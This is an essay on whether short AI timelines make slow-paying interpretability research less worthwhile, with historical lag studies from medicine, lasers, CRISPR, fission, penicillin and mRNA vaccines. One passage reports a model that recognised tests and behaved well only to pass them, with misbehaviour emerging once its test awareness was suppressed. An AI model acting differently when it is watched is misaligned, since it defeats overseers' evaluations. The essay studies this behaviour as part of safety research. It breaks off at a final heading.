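# Slow Payoffs from Basic Research and Short AI Timelines: The Case of Interpretability

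## Why would short AI timelines count against basic research?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, often by examining the network's internal activity. It is needed because of how these systems are made. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, billions in a modern language model. No one writes these numbers by hand; a training procedure adjusts them gradually until the network does well on its training examples. Developers choose how a model learns but don't specify what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

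Findings in interpretability can be concrete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes what happens inside one of its models when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal pattern that stands for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which, together with one for "capital", triggers Austin. Researchers call such a chain a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's parts that, they claim, carries out one behaviour. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic's researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand and expected a single model to contain millions.

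Much of the interest in interpretability comes from worries about safety. Developers mostly check a model from the outside. They question it, try to trick it into misbehaving, and train it not to give bad answers. Barez and colleagues regard these methods as unreliable against a model that has learned to deceive. Such a model could behave well only while it is being tested. Amodei likens this kind of checking to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He would prefer something closer to a medical scan, which would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power before release and could be repeated after retraining to see whether the problem was gone. He wants the scan early because he expects future systems to be highly autonomous and central to the economy and national security, and he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

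The deadline in this debate is usually the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that most readers took the term to mean something much smaller. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019). Those measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

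An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. It is best expressed as a probability distribution, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes definitions of advanced AI based on what a system can do from those based on its effects on the economy or society, such as transformative AI. Forecasters often use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records about two milestones. Their median year was 2028 for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software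 tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. It was 2047 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. Someone who holds both views has short or long timelines depending on the milestone.

Basic research aims to understand something, without a particular use in view. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide for collecting statistics on research, defines it in similar terms and distinguishes two kinds. "Pure" basic research seeks knowledge for its own sake. "Oriented" basic research has no specific use in view either, but researchers expect the knowledge to help with a recognised problem, as in broad work on saving energy. Most interpretability research motivated by safety looks like the oriented kind. Its practitioners are already watching for uses, while a nineteenth-century physicist may not have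 been, and this is one reason to be careful with historical comparisons.

The payoff lag, the number of years between a basic finding and its first important use, depends heavily on where one starts counting. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding that goes back to 1996, but researchers first extracted features from models with billions of parameters around 2024. Counting from 1996 instead of 2024 makes the lag almost three decades longer.

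### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case against open-ended interpretability research is short:

1. A deep understanding of neural networks will take decades to become useful, as deep understanding did in other sciences.
2. Transformative AI may arrive within years.
3. Open-ended work will therefore pay off too late, and researchers should put their effort into quicker projects.

Nobody knows how long basic research will take to pay off or how much time is left, so what matters is the chance that it pays off in time.

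The claim that basic research takes decades to pay off rests on an analogy with older sciences, and that analogy could fail in two ways. Those sciences may have paid off faster than people remember, which can be measured. Or they may have been slow for reasons that do not apply to interpretability. A neural network is software, so a researcher can read every value inside it, change one, and run it again a minute later. Amodei encourages neuroscientists to join the field partly because data are so much easier to collect from artificial networks than from living ones. A finding about software also needs no factory before someone can use it. Finally, the OECD warns against treating its categories of basic research, applied research, and development as a fixed sequence, and notes that basic research can lead directly to new products.

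These points apply more to using a finding than to making it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who defends the goal of full understanding, concedes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures of success researchers can devise, so they have to track progress with weaker ones. If discovery is the slow part, the ease of deploying software will not make the research pay off in time.

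The claim that transformative AI may arrive within ten years fits both a one-in-ten chance and a nine-in-ten chance, which call for very different research programmes. Open Philanthropy's published estimate, made twenty years ahead and repeated by Muehlhauser, was a cautious one of at least a 10% chance by 2036. Muehlhauser adds that the date could be when a change of that size becomes more or less settled, rather than when the world has felt its full effects. The deadline for interpretability could differ from both. It comes earlier if the dangerous decisions concern systems that precede transformative AI, and later if society can still correct its course afterwards. Current forecasts also leave a real chance that transformative AI is a long way off.

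Someone can accept both claims and still reject the conclusion that researchers should switch projects. In April 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, interpretability would be ready only after the AI it is needed for. Yet he argued that more scientists should join the field, and that governments should restrict chip exports to China so that democracies gain a lead of a year or two and can spend part of it on getting interpretability ready. Someone who concludes that researchers should switch must assume that neither date will move much, or at least that switching does more good than trying to move them.

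Step 3 depends on two further assumptions. One is that research will continue at its present speed. If AI systems learn to do research, as they do in many short-timeline forecasts, the acceleration factor (how many years of research at today's human pace fit into one calendar year with AI help) could rise well above one, and the lag would shrink along with the time left.

The other is that unfinished work is worth nothing. Vladimir Nesov disputes this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He argues that a research agenda humans have no hope of completing can still guide the research of future AIs, and that without such agendas people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about priorities. This is a fair point, but it shows only that unfinished work has some value. Charbel-Raphaël objected in a comment on the essay that an hour spent on deep theory is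 an hour taken from safety work on existing systems, and that a badly aimed agenda might entrench bad ideas. Nesov was also thinking mainly of other fields, such as decision theory. He placed the interpretability of language models among the subjects that more plausibly have short-term applications, which amounts to doubting step 1.

Some people reach the same conclusion without assuming short timelines. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. But it says it would favour frequent empirical checks even if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) were twenty years away, because such checks speed up research. If the team expected AGI later, its work would be somewhat less urgent, but much of its advice would still apply.

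### What counts as a payoff

The argument also treats "useful" as a single threshold, when people in this field use the word for at least three different achievements.

The most modest achievement is informing one safety decision. Someone examines the inside of a model before its release, and what they find changes what the company believes about the model or does with it. A harder achievement is a method that works reliably on the strongest models, so that an evaluator can apply it to the next system and trust the result without doing new research. The hardest is understanding the network almost completely, well enough to rule out hidden problems as well as find some of them. Amodei's scan belongs with the reliable methods, since it would have a high probability of catching a wide range of faults but would not require anyone to explain everything in the network.

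In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field should judge its work by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research. They report growing concern that much of the work so far has had no practical impact, which they attribute more to a lack of suitable evaluation criteria than to a lack of methods. By their standard, an explanation counts as a success once it changes a decision, even if the explanation is partial, and elegance alone is not enough.

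In 2025, before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended, and found a rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind's account, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. A team at Anthropic then partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers add or subtract to change its behaviour. They computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

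This research was quick to help with one safety decision. The team used that vector in the audit almost as soon as they found it, since both steps belonged to the same project. (The lag would be longer if counted from the first research on steering vectors.) It is harder to say whether the project also produced a reliable method. Some other vectors removed every verbal sign of test awareness but did not bring out the bad behaviour, so the researchers had to investigate further. The vector might also have carried concepts connected with misbehaviour, and so caused some of what the team then measured. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened, but anyone who uses the technique on a new model would have to check again.

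The project is a very small step towards near-complete understanding. The researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model, and Google DeepMind's team, looking back over several years of the field's work, judged that near-complete reverse-engineering was still "far out of reach". The project succeeded immediately by the most modest measure, but by the most demanding one it has not yet succeeded, and success may be decades away. Whether it is true of this project that interpretability "takes decades" or "already works" therefore depends on which achievement the speaker means.

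Researchers have organised themselves roughly along this divide. Ambitious interpretability aims at a complete or nearly complete account of how a network works. Gao accepts that this may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. Pragmatic interpretability aims at partial understanding good enough for a particular safety problem. Its practitioners measure their progress on proxy tasks, which use today's models to stand in for problems they expect with future ones. Sonnet 4.5, for example, stood in for much more capable models, in which researchers ultimately want to suppress test awareness but which they cannot yet study. The three-step argument is strongest against the ambitious programme. Whether the proxy task resembles the future problem closely enough is the more pressing doubt about a pragmatic project.

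## How long did basic research in biology and physics take to find uses?

Step 1 of the argument is that deep understanding took decades to become useful in other sciences. Medicine is the best place to check this, because researchers have measured the lag there repeatedly, and a treatment's papers, trials and licences are dated.

### Tracing treatments back and following findings forward

A much-quoted estimate puts the median time from the first description of a treatment to the first highly cited study claiming its benefits at 24 years. It comes from *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Alexiou and colleagues, 2008), which covered treatments whose benefits were claimed in at least one study published from 1990 to 2004 and cited more than 1,000 times. For each treatment, the researchers looked for the earliest paper or patent on how to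 prepare, isolate or synthesise it. The middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. The surgeon David Gorski discusses the paper at length on Science-Based Medicine.

This lag ends with the publication of a highly cited paper, not with approval or first use, although people often take it for the time that successful treatments needed to reach patients. Oestrogens and vitamin E, for example, had been around for many decades before the highly cited claims of the 1990s that they saved lives. Not every treatment in the sample worked, either. Where later research contradicted the claims or found smaller benefits, the median lag was 44 years, compared with about 17 where the results held up or went unchallenged. The 17-year figure is the better measure of real payoffs, though lags in that group ranged from 4 to 50 years. It rose to 22 years when the team counted from the first description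 of any drug in the same class.

Some of the same researchers had earlier started from promising findings and traced them forward to their uses. For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), they collected 101 articles published in six leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, each with a clear statement that its finding promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of those to a trial with a favourable result. Regulators had licensed five for clinical use, and only one was in extensive use.

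The follow-up lasted about 20 years, so it may have missed a few late successes. It probably didn't miss many, because findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely led to one later. These papers advertised a medical use, and basic research with no intended use presumably did worse over the same period.

It is tempting to average the two results or to ask which is right, but they measure different quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a finding ever becomes useful, and *F(T)* the share of useful findings that became useful within *T* years. The chance that a new finding pays off within *T* years is then

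*p* × *F(T)*.

Tracing back from well-known treatments can only measure *F(T)*, because the sample contains no failures. Following findings forward measures the product *p* × *F(T)*, which is what someone with a deadline needs. Suppose *p* is 5%, roughly the share of the 101 findings that had won a licence. A quarter of the treatments in the 2008 sample took 14 years or less, so a new finding would have about one chance in 80 of becoming a treatment within 14 years. Its chance within 24 years would be 2.5%, far below the even chance that a reader might infer from a "median of 24 years". The two studies used different end points, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 101 findings themselves have no median lag, since most of them never reached a trial.

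This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. It mostly distorts the odds of success. The growth of science separately distorts the lags, because any list of recent successes has more young findings to draw on than old ones. Suppose the number of findings doubles every 20 years, and findings that take 40 years to find a use are as common as those that take 20. The 40-year findings will turn up half as often on the list, because half as many findings existed when they were made. Studies that work backward from successes in a growing field therefore make lags look shorter than they are.

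The 5% success rate applies to single findings, so a field with that rate can still be worth funding. Someone who funds the whole field gets all 101 findings, and one widely used treatment may be worth more than the cost of the other hundred. The forward study provides little evidence about how long a field takes to produce its first important use, which is closer to what people argue about in interpretability.

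### Seventeen years from where to where?

Health researchers often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Several teams have arrived at this number, but they measured different intervals, so their agreement supports it less than it seems to.

Balas and Bohen (2000) obtained 17 years by adding together other people's estimates for successive stages, from original research to routine use. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, which makes the total 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues (2003) looked at five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the references in recent papers back through four generations of earlier papers. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 for the other three. These figures measure the time between scientific papers and don't include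 the time until hospitals used the results. Economists who valued British research on heart disease also used 17 years. They had found about 13 years between a paper and the clinical guideline that cited it, and they added the time between funding and publication.

So the agreement on 17 is largely a coincidence. Even for drugs alone, accurate estimates can differ by a factor of three or more, depending on where they start and end. American drugs took about eight years to get from the start of clinical testing to marketing approval. Cockburn and Henderson (1996) found around 28 years in their case histories, with a range from 11 to 67, between the scientific work that made a drug possible and its arrival on the market.

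Outside medicine, the best-known estimate is much shorter. Mansfield (1991) asked American manufacturers about products they had introduced between 1975 and 1985 that depended on recent academic research, and found an average gap of about seven years between the research and the product. Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before each product appeared, so the average was bound to be well below 15. The sample covered electronics, chemicals, metals and other industries as well as drugs, so the estimate seems encouraging for interpretability, which is a software field. But it measures only how fast industry can pick up a usable academic result, and leaves out how long the older science beneath that result had gone unused.

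### Hindsight and TRACES

A dispute from the 1960s shows how a study's time window can shape its answer. The US military had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and officials wanted to know what the money had bought. The resulting study, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covered 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a navigation satellite.

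Teams of military and civilian specialists compared each system with the one it replaced and listed what was new. They then traced each advance through interviews, starting with the engineers who had used it and working back to whoever first had the idea. They counted each step as one "event", meaning a new idea and the work done to test it. Of the 710 events they documented, they classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for about 0.3% of the events, or roughly two.

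The method excluded most older science before the count began, so the result is weaker evidence against basic research than it looks. If the earlier weapon system had used a cruder form of a technology, the team traced that technology back only to the time of the earlier system. They traced entirely new technologies back to about 1945. They relaxed these cutoffs for science and accepted some events from as early as 1935. Anything the old and new systems had in common did not count, however much both depended on it. Hindsight's final report concedes that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law would far outnumber the recent events if they were counted. It adds that undirected science had been "of immense value" over 50 years or more, and that the study's data support no valid conclusion about the long-term value of such work.

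The scoring also mattered, because each event had the same weight and the transistor counted for as much as a better way of welding aluminium. The project's director defended this by arguing that a transistor is of little use in a missile's computer if the capacitors leak and the power supply is a lead battery. That is a fair point about one weapon, but equal weighting is a poor guide to spending a research budget, because the transistor was also used in many other products.

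Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately to check whether different investigators would get the same answer. Although one team examined almost 40% more events than the other, it caught about 90% of the other team's events and found much the same pattern. The method was therefore reasonably repeatable, but both teams searched the same period.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a reply to Hindsight. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968) examined five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced each one back as far as the evidence led, in places to the 1850s. They traced ferrites,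 which served as computer memory in the 1950s, to work on crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of the key events were basic, or "non-mission," research. Such research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, beginning at the point where Hindsight's search had stopped.

By a rough calculation from the TRACES figures, a 20-year window would lower the non-mission share of events from 70% to just over half, which can explain part of the disagreement. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If 70 out of 100 events were non-mission, the window would keep only 21 of them. It would keep about 19 of the other 30, if all of those followed the timing of mission-oriented research.

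The decision about where to stop changes the figure a lot, but not nearly enough to reach 0.3%, so other choices must account for the rest. Hindsight subtracted everything the previous weapon already had. It also kept counting events after engineers had begun to develop a system, when most of the work is technological, while TRACES stopped at the innovation. For the Minuteman II missile, 60% of events came after development began. Hindsight classed the creation of a new material as technology, whereas a TRACES team, working without a detailed rulebook, could have called the same work non-mission research. Each study's findings also favoured the kind of research its sponsor mostly funded.

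In many of Hindsight's charts, the events thin out more than five years before a system's development. This might mean that a longer window would have added little, but the method would produce this thinning anyway, because it excluded advances that a system's predecessor already had. Hindsight's investigators thought of a better test, comparing a military radio of 1966 with one of 1916 instead of with its immediate predecessor. They judged this possible but much harder, because almost every component had changed.

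Hindsight's less famous findings, on directed basic research, are useful for interpretability. This research was done to solve a specific problem that someone had assigned. Its results took a median of nine years to get into the design of a weapon, while some results of undirected research took 20 years or more. Much of the science that proved useful was what the report calls a "mop-up" effort, in which scientists explained technology that engineers were already using with some success without knowing in detail how or why it worked. For example, trouble extracting information from radar signals led to research on filter theory, which led to better radars. Noisy torpedo propellers led to studies of cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and then to quieter propellers.

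Interpretability resembles this more than it resembles the physics of 1917, because engineers built working neural networks first and researchers are now trying to explain them. If the resemblance holds, nine years is a more natural starting guess than several decades. But that figure rests on only about 64 science events, 9% of the total. The window also cut off any lag much longer than two or three decades, so the true median was probably higher. Each lag was measured only until a result entered a design, which may have been years before anyone relied on the weapon. And a torpedo designer needed only a quieter propeller, a far more modest goal than near-complete understanding of a network.

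### From stimulated emission to the laser

The laser is a standard example of a slow payoff from physics. Its principle, stimulated emission, comes from a paper that Albert Einstein published in 1917. Einstein wanted to derive Planck's law, the formula for how much light a hot body gives off at each frequency. He imagined atoms with two energy levels, *N₁* of them in the lower level and *N₂* in the upper one, surrounded by radiation of density *ρ*. Atoms in the lower level absorb light at a rate *BN₁ρ*. Atoms in the upper level fall back of their own accord at a rate *AN₂*. These two processes alone give the wrong formula. Einstein therefore added a third, in which passing light prompts an atom in the upper level to release more light of the same kind, at a rate *BN₂ρ*. When the upward and downward rates balance,

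*ρ* = (*A*/*B*) / (*N₁*/*N₂* − 1),

and this becomes Planck's law once *N₁*/*N₂* has the value it takes in thermal equilibrium.

Einstein added stimulated emission to make his theory come out right, and for a long time it had no other use. Light passing through a material gets stronger only if more atoms are in the upper energy level than in the lower, and in equilibrium more are always in the lower. In 1928 Rudolf Ladenburg and Hans Kopfermann measured an effect of stimulated emission in glowing neon gas. Their measurement confirmed Einstein's idea, but it didn't give anyone who later built a device the idea for it.

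The next decisive step came more than 20 years later. Charles Townes had designed radar-based bombing systems at Bell Labs during the Second World War and then moved to Columbia University. In the spring of 1951, according to the magazine Invention & Technology, he realized that molecules could generate microwaves in place of free electrons. In 1954 Townes, James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger had a working device, the maser, which used stimulated emission in ammonia. Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a design for a visible-light version in 1958, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser, from a ruby rod and a flash lamp, in May 1960.

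Some uses of the laser came much sooner than others. Doctors in New York destroyed a tumour in a patient's retina with a ruby laser in late 1961. A supermarket in Ohio scanned its first barcode with a laser in 1974, compact disc players went on sale in 1982, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic telephone cable opened in 1988. The eye operation came 44 years after Einstein's 1917 paper, and the cable came 71 years after it. The lag to the first use is shorter if masers count, because radio astronomers were using them as very low-noise amplifiers before the laser existed.

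### From a bacterial oddity to a gene therapy

The biological counterpart began in 1987, when Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were studying a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* and noticed a short stretch of DNA nearby that repeated several times at regular intervals. They reported the repeats and said they did not know what they were for. In 1993 Francisco Mojica, in Spain, described similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe only distantly related to *E. coli*, which suggested that the repeats did something important. The name CRISPR, for these repeats, appeared in print in 2002.

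In 2005, three groups found that the stretches of DNA between the repeats in CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses that attack bacteria, which suggested that bacteria keep a record of past infections. In 2007, scientists at Danisco, a food company that wanted to protect its yoghurt cultures from viruses, showed that bacteria became resistant to a virus after adding a piece of its DNA between the repeats. This finding already had a commercial use, because producers could select virus-resistant bacteria.

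In 2012 a team led by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that Cas9, one of the system's proteins, would cut DNA at a chosen place if given a matching strand of RNA. Early in 2013 other groups used it to edit human cells, and laboratories around the world adopted it almost at once. Patients with inherited blood disorders began to receive an experimental CRISPR treatment in 2019. In November 2023, 36 years after Ishino's paper, Britain became the first country to approve the treatment, under the name Casgevy, for sickle cell disease and a severe form of beta thalassaemia.

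The 36-year figure counts from only one of the discoveries behind Casgevy. The therapy switches off part of the control system for a gene called BCL11A, so that the patient's body goes back to making the form of haemoglobin it made before birth. Geneticists worked out that gene's role in 2007 and 2008, and counted from then, the therapy took about 15 years. Important inventions usually draw on several lines of research, as TRACES found for ferrites, and people who want a dramatic lag count from the oldest one.

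The table gives the lags for both cases from several reasonable starting points.

| Counting from | Years to a working tool | Years to a later use |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's paper (1917) | 43, to the first laser (1960) | 57, to the supermarket scanner (1974) |
| Townes's idea (1951) | 9 | 23 |
| Schawlow and Townes's design (1958) | 2 | 16 |
| First sighting of CRISPR repeats (1987) | 26, to edited human cells (2013) | 36, to an approved therapy (2023) |
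| The match with viral DNA (2005) | 8 | 18 |
| Cutting DNA at a chosen place (2012) | 1 | 11 |

In both cases, most of the time passed before anyone had a particular device or therapy in mind. Once someone did, a working tool followed within a decade. The earlier research was still necessary, since Townes needed Einstein's result and Doudna and Charpentier needed the work on bacterial immunity. The same discovery can therefore be said to have taken 40 years or ten, depending on whether the count starts with the early research or with the idea for a specific use.

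Both cases are also subject to survivorship bias, since they are famous because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the other odd bits of bacterial DNA that biologists reported in the 1980s and that led to nothing useful. Someone who takes them as a model for interpretability has to decide which row of the table matches the field's current stage. A reliable method within ten years would not be unusual if researchers already have their equivalent of Townes's idea, but if the central idea is still missing, these cases put no upper limit on the wait. The people working on CRISPR in 2004 could not have said how close they were to a use, and it isn't obvious that interpretability researchers can judge their own progress any better.

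## Why were the delays long, and what has shortened them?

A payoff lag of several decades consists of different kinds of waiting, and a deadline helps with only some of them. Between a basic finding and its first important use there are roughly six stages:

1. Someone finds the phenomenon.
2. Someone sees a use for it.
3. The idea waits for other tools or knowledge.
4. Engineers build something that works.
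5. Someone tests it and, where the law requires it, a regulator approves it.
6. People take it up.

In real projects these stages overlap, and researchers skip some and go back to others. Most of the laser's long lag passed before anyone saw a use for it. Much of CRISPR's lag was at the first stage, because biologists had seen the repeats but did not know what they were.

*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney and colleagues, 2015) measured the later stages for seven treatments and public health measures. It counted the years from when someone had settled on a defined treatment to test until Britain began to introduce it nationally. The totals ran from 18 to 49 years. The table gives the years spent at each stage for five of the seven.

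| Treatment | Before research in people | Research in people, up to the first review of the evidence | From review to national policy | From policy to national use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a heart drug | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for aneurysms of the main abdominal artery | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
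| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |

Research in people took at least 12 years in every row of the table, and much of that time was well spent. For example, screening finds some aneurysms that would never have burst, so it sends some men for dangerous surgery they didn't need. Only a large trial could show whether screening did more good than harm. The therapy for depression took ten years to get from policy to national use, and that delay is harder to defend. Britain had too few trained therapists, and progress came when the health service paid to train more. The researchers had the impression that avoidable delays were more common during discovery, though they warned against generalising from seven cases.

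Some of the same researchers returned to the subject during the COVID-19 pandemic. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways to shorten a lag: spend more, work in parallel, start one stage before the previous one has finished and accept the risk, and improve procedures. American regulators, for example, let companies apply for approval of HIV drugs before completing large trials, and those drugs had the shortest development times. All four methods work best when researchers already have a candidate worth testing.

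Industry involvement may also shorten the delay. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* tracked 101 promising findings from around 1980 and found that those with an author from industry reached clinical testing about eight times faster. The uncertainty is wide (roughly three to nineteen times), and companies may have joined the projects that were already closest to a drug.

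### Fission

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of scientists rushing to apply a discovery. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium hit by neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements. The first bomb test took place in July 1945, about six and a half years later.

Nobody had expected nuclear fission, but physicists were well prepared to understand it. According to AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, they had spent the 1930s bombarding nuclei and working out what made some of them stable. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had a physical model of the splitting nucleus almost at once. In February 1939 Niels Bohr proposed that the uranium split by slow neutrons was a rare form, uranium-235. By March, three groups had found that each fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Leo Szilard, who had been interested in chain reactions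 for years, saw a use for fission immediately. All this happened before he and Enrico Fermi got their first $6,000 from a US government committee in early 1940.

Wartime money mostly shortened the time it took to build the atomic bomb. No one knew which method of separating uranium-235 would work at industrial scale, so the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the American agency that ran wartime research, paid for several until one succeeded. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) treats this deliberate duplication as typical of research in a crisis. The bomb project cost nearly $2 billion, more than 90% of which went on factories and fissionable material.

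The figure of six and a half years also leaves out a delay at the first stage. Segrè (1989), a member of Fermi's group in Rome, recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that the group bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934. Almost five years passed before anyone realised that the neutrons were splitting uranium nuclei.

Two later episodes look more like discovery under pressure. In May 1940 the Princeton theorist Louis Turner proposed that the common form of uranium would turn into heavier elements when it absorbed neutrons, and that one of these, element 94, would probably split as easily as uranium-235. A Berkeley team isolated the element, plutonium, in March 1941 and found that it did split that easily. This opened a second route to the bomb, one that needed no isotope separation.

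In the other episode, the Manhattan Project planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left too long in a reactor would pick up an unwanted form, plutonium-240, which could set off the reaction before the pieces met. Measurements in 1944 confirmed this, and on 17 July the project abandoned the plutonium gun. That left implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. It "looked like a long shot", according to the US Department of Energy's history of the project. The laboratory at Los Alamos reorganised around the problem, and an implosion device exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, just under a year after the gun was abandoned.

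### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing the bacteria on a plate, and published the finding the next year. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that nobody made progress in isolating the active substance over the following decade.

People could already see a use for penicillin. Doctors had wanted a chemical that would kill microbes without harming the patient since the start of the twentieth century, and Fleming sent samples of the mould to anyone who asked, hoping they would purify it. But penicillin was unstable and hard to extract, and *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that this made people doubt it could ever be a drug. Interest in the search for such chemicals had also faded by the early 1930s, but it recovered when the sulfa drugs, a separate German discovery, turned out to work.

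In 1939 Howard Florey put together a team at Oxford that included a specialist in growing fungi and the biochemist Ernst Chain, who purified penicillin. They injected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four. By morning those four were alive and the others were dead. The team published its results in August 1940. In less than two years, a small group had done what no one had managed in the previous ten. Much of that decade's delay therefore looks like neglect that money could have prevented, although chemists may also have had better methods by 1939.

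The war shortened the delay before mass production. In 1941 the United States did not have enough penicillin to treat one patient, and at the end of 1942 it had enough for fewer than 100. By September 1943 there was enough for the Allied armed forces. Researchers had found a cheap nutrient in the waste from making cornstarch, and on a mouldy cantaloupe they had found a strain that produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Drug companies learned to grow the mould in deep, aerated tanks. The OSRD also paid for a large effort to synthesise penicillin, but the wartime supply came from mould.

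Scientists at a yeast company in occupied Delft began working on penicillin in secret in 1943, with only Fleming's 1929 paper to guide them. They tested 18 strains of mould and later got help from a Swiss journal article that described the Allies' methods. By July 1944 they were producing penicillin in milk bottles. Once there was good reason to believe in the drug, even a company working in secret could make some of it, though making enough for armies took the American programme.

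### Messenger RNA vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and two vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA) had emergency authorisation by the end of that year. The average vaccine had previously taken more than ten years to develop (Messan, Sulima and colleagues, 2023, *The research foundation for COVID-19 vaccine development*). Urgency alone had never produced a vaccine this quickly. Even the accelerated response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak took five years to get from the first human trials to a vaccine.

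An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that make the patient's own cells produce a piece of the virus, which trains the immune system to recognise it. Scientists discovered mRNA in 1961. The fatty particles that deliver it in modern vaccines came 40 years later, and drug developers had tried them in trials of rabies and influenza vaccines by 2015, according to *Vaccines' New Era-RNA Vaccine*. Another obstacle was the immune reaction that injected mRNA provoked against itself. *Messenger RNA-Based Therapeutics and Vaccines* explains that researchers solved this in 2005 by swapping one of the mRNA's building blocks for a slightly different natural one. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* credits earlier work on MERS, a related coronavirus, with showing how to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Moderna's vaccine used that design. The lag was 59 years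 from the discovery of mRNA but less than a year from the virus's genome.

Much of this groundwork came from people who were working on something else. Messan and colleagues checked what the 141 most prolific authors of COVID-19 vaccine papers had published in the ten years before the pandemic. Influenza, cancer and HIV were among the most common backgrounds, and coronaviruses ranked fifth. But among the papers that vaccine researchers cited, those on coronaviruses outnumbered those from any other field by about three to one. That count wasn't limited to papers from before the pandemic, so some of the lead may come from pandemic papers citing one another.

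The time saved on vaccines in 2020 came from faster design, testing, approval and manufacture. Companies continued animal studies while the first human trials were under way, and public money covered much of the financial risk of moving so quickly. Manufacturers prepared to produce vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Projects also spent less time waiting in queues, because one disease had priority everywhere and many laboratories had shut down all other work. Hanney and colleagues, writing while the vaccines were still being developed, doubted that all of these conditions would occur again. *Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines* adds that speed depends heavily on the biology of the infectious agent, so a vaccine for the next virus might take longer.

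### Can a deadline speed up discovery?

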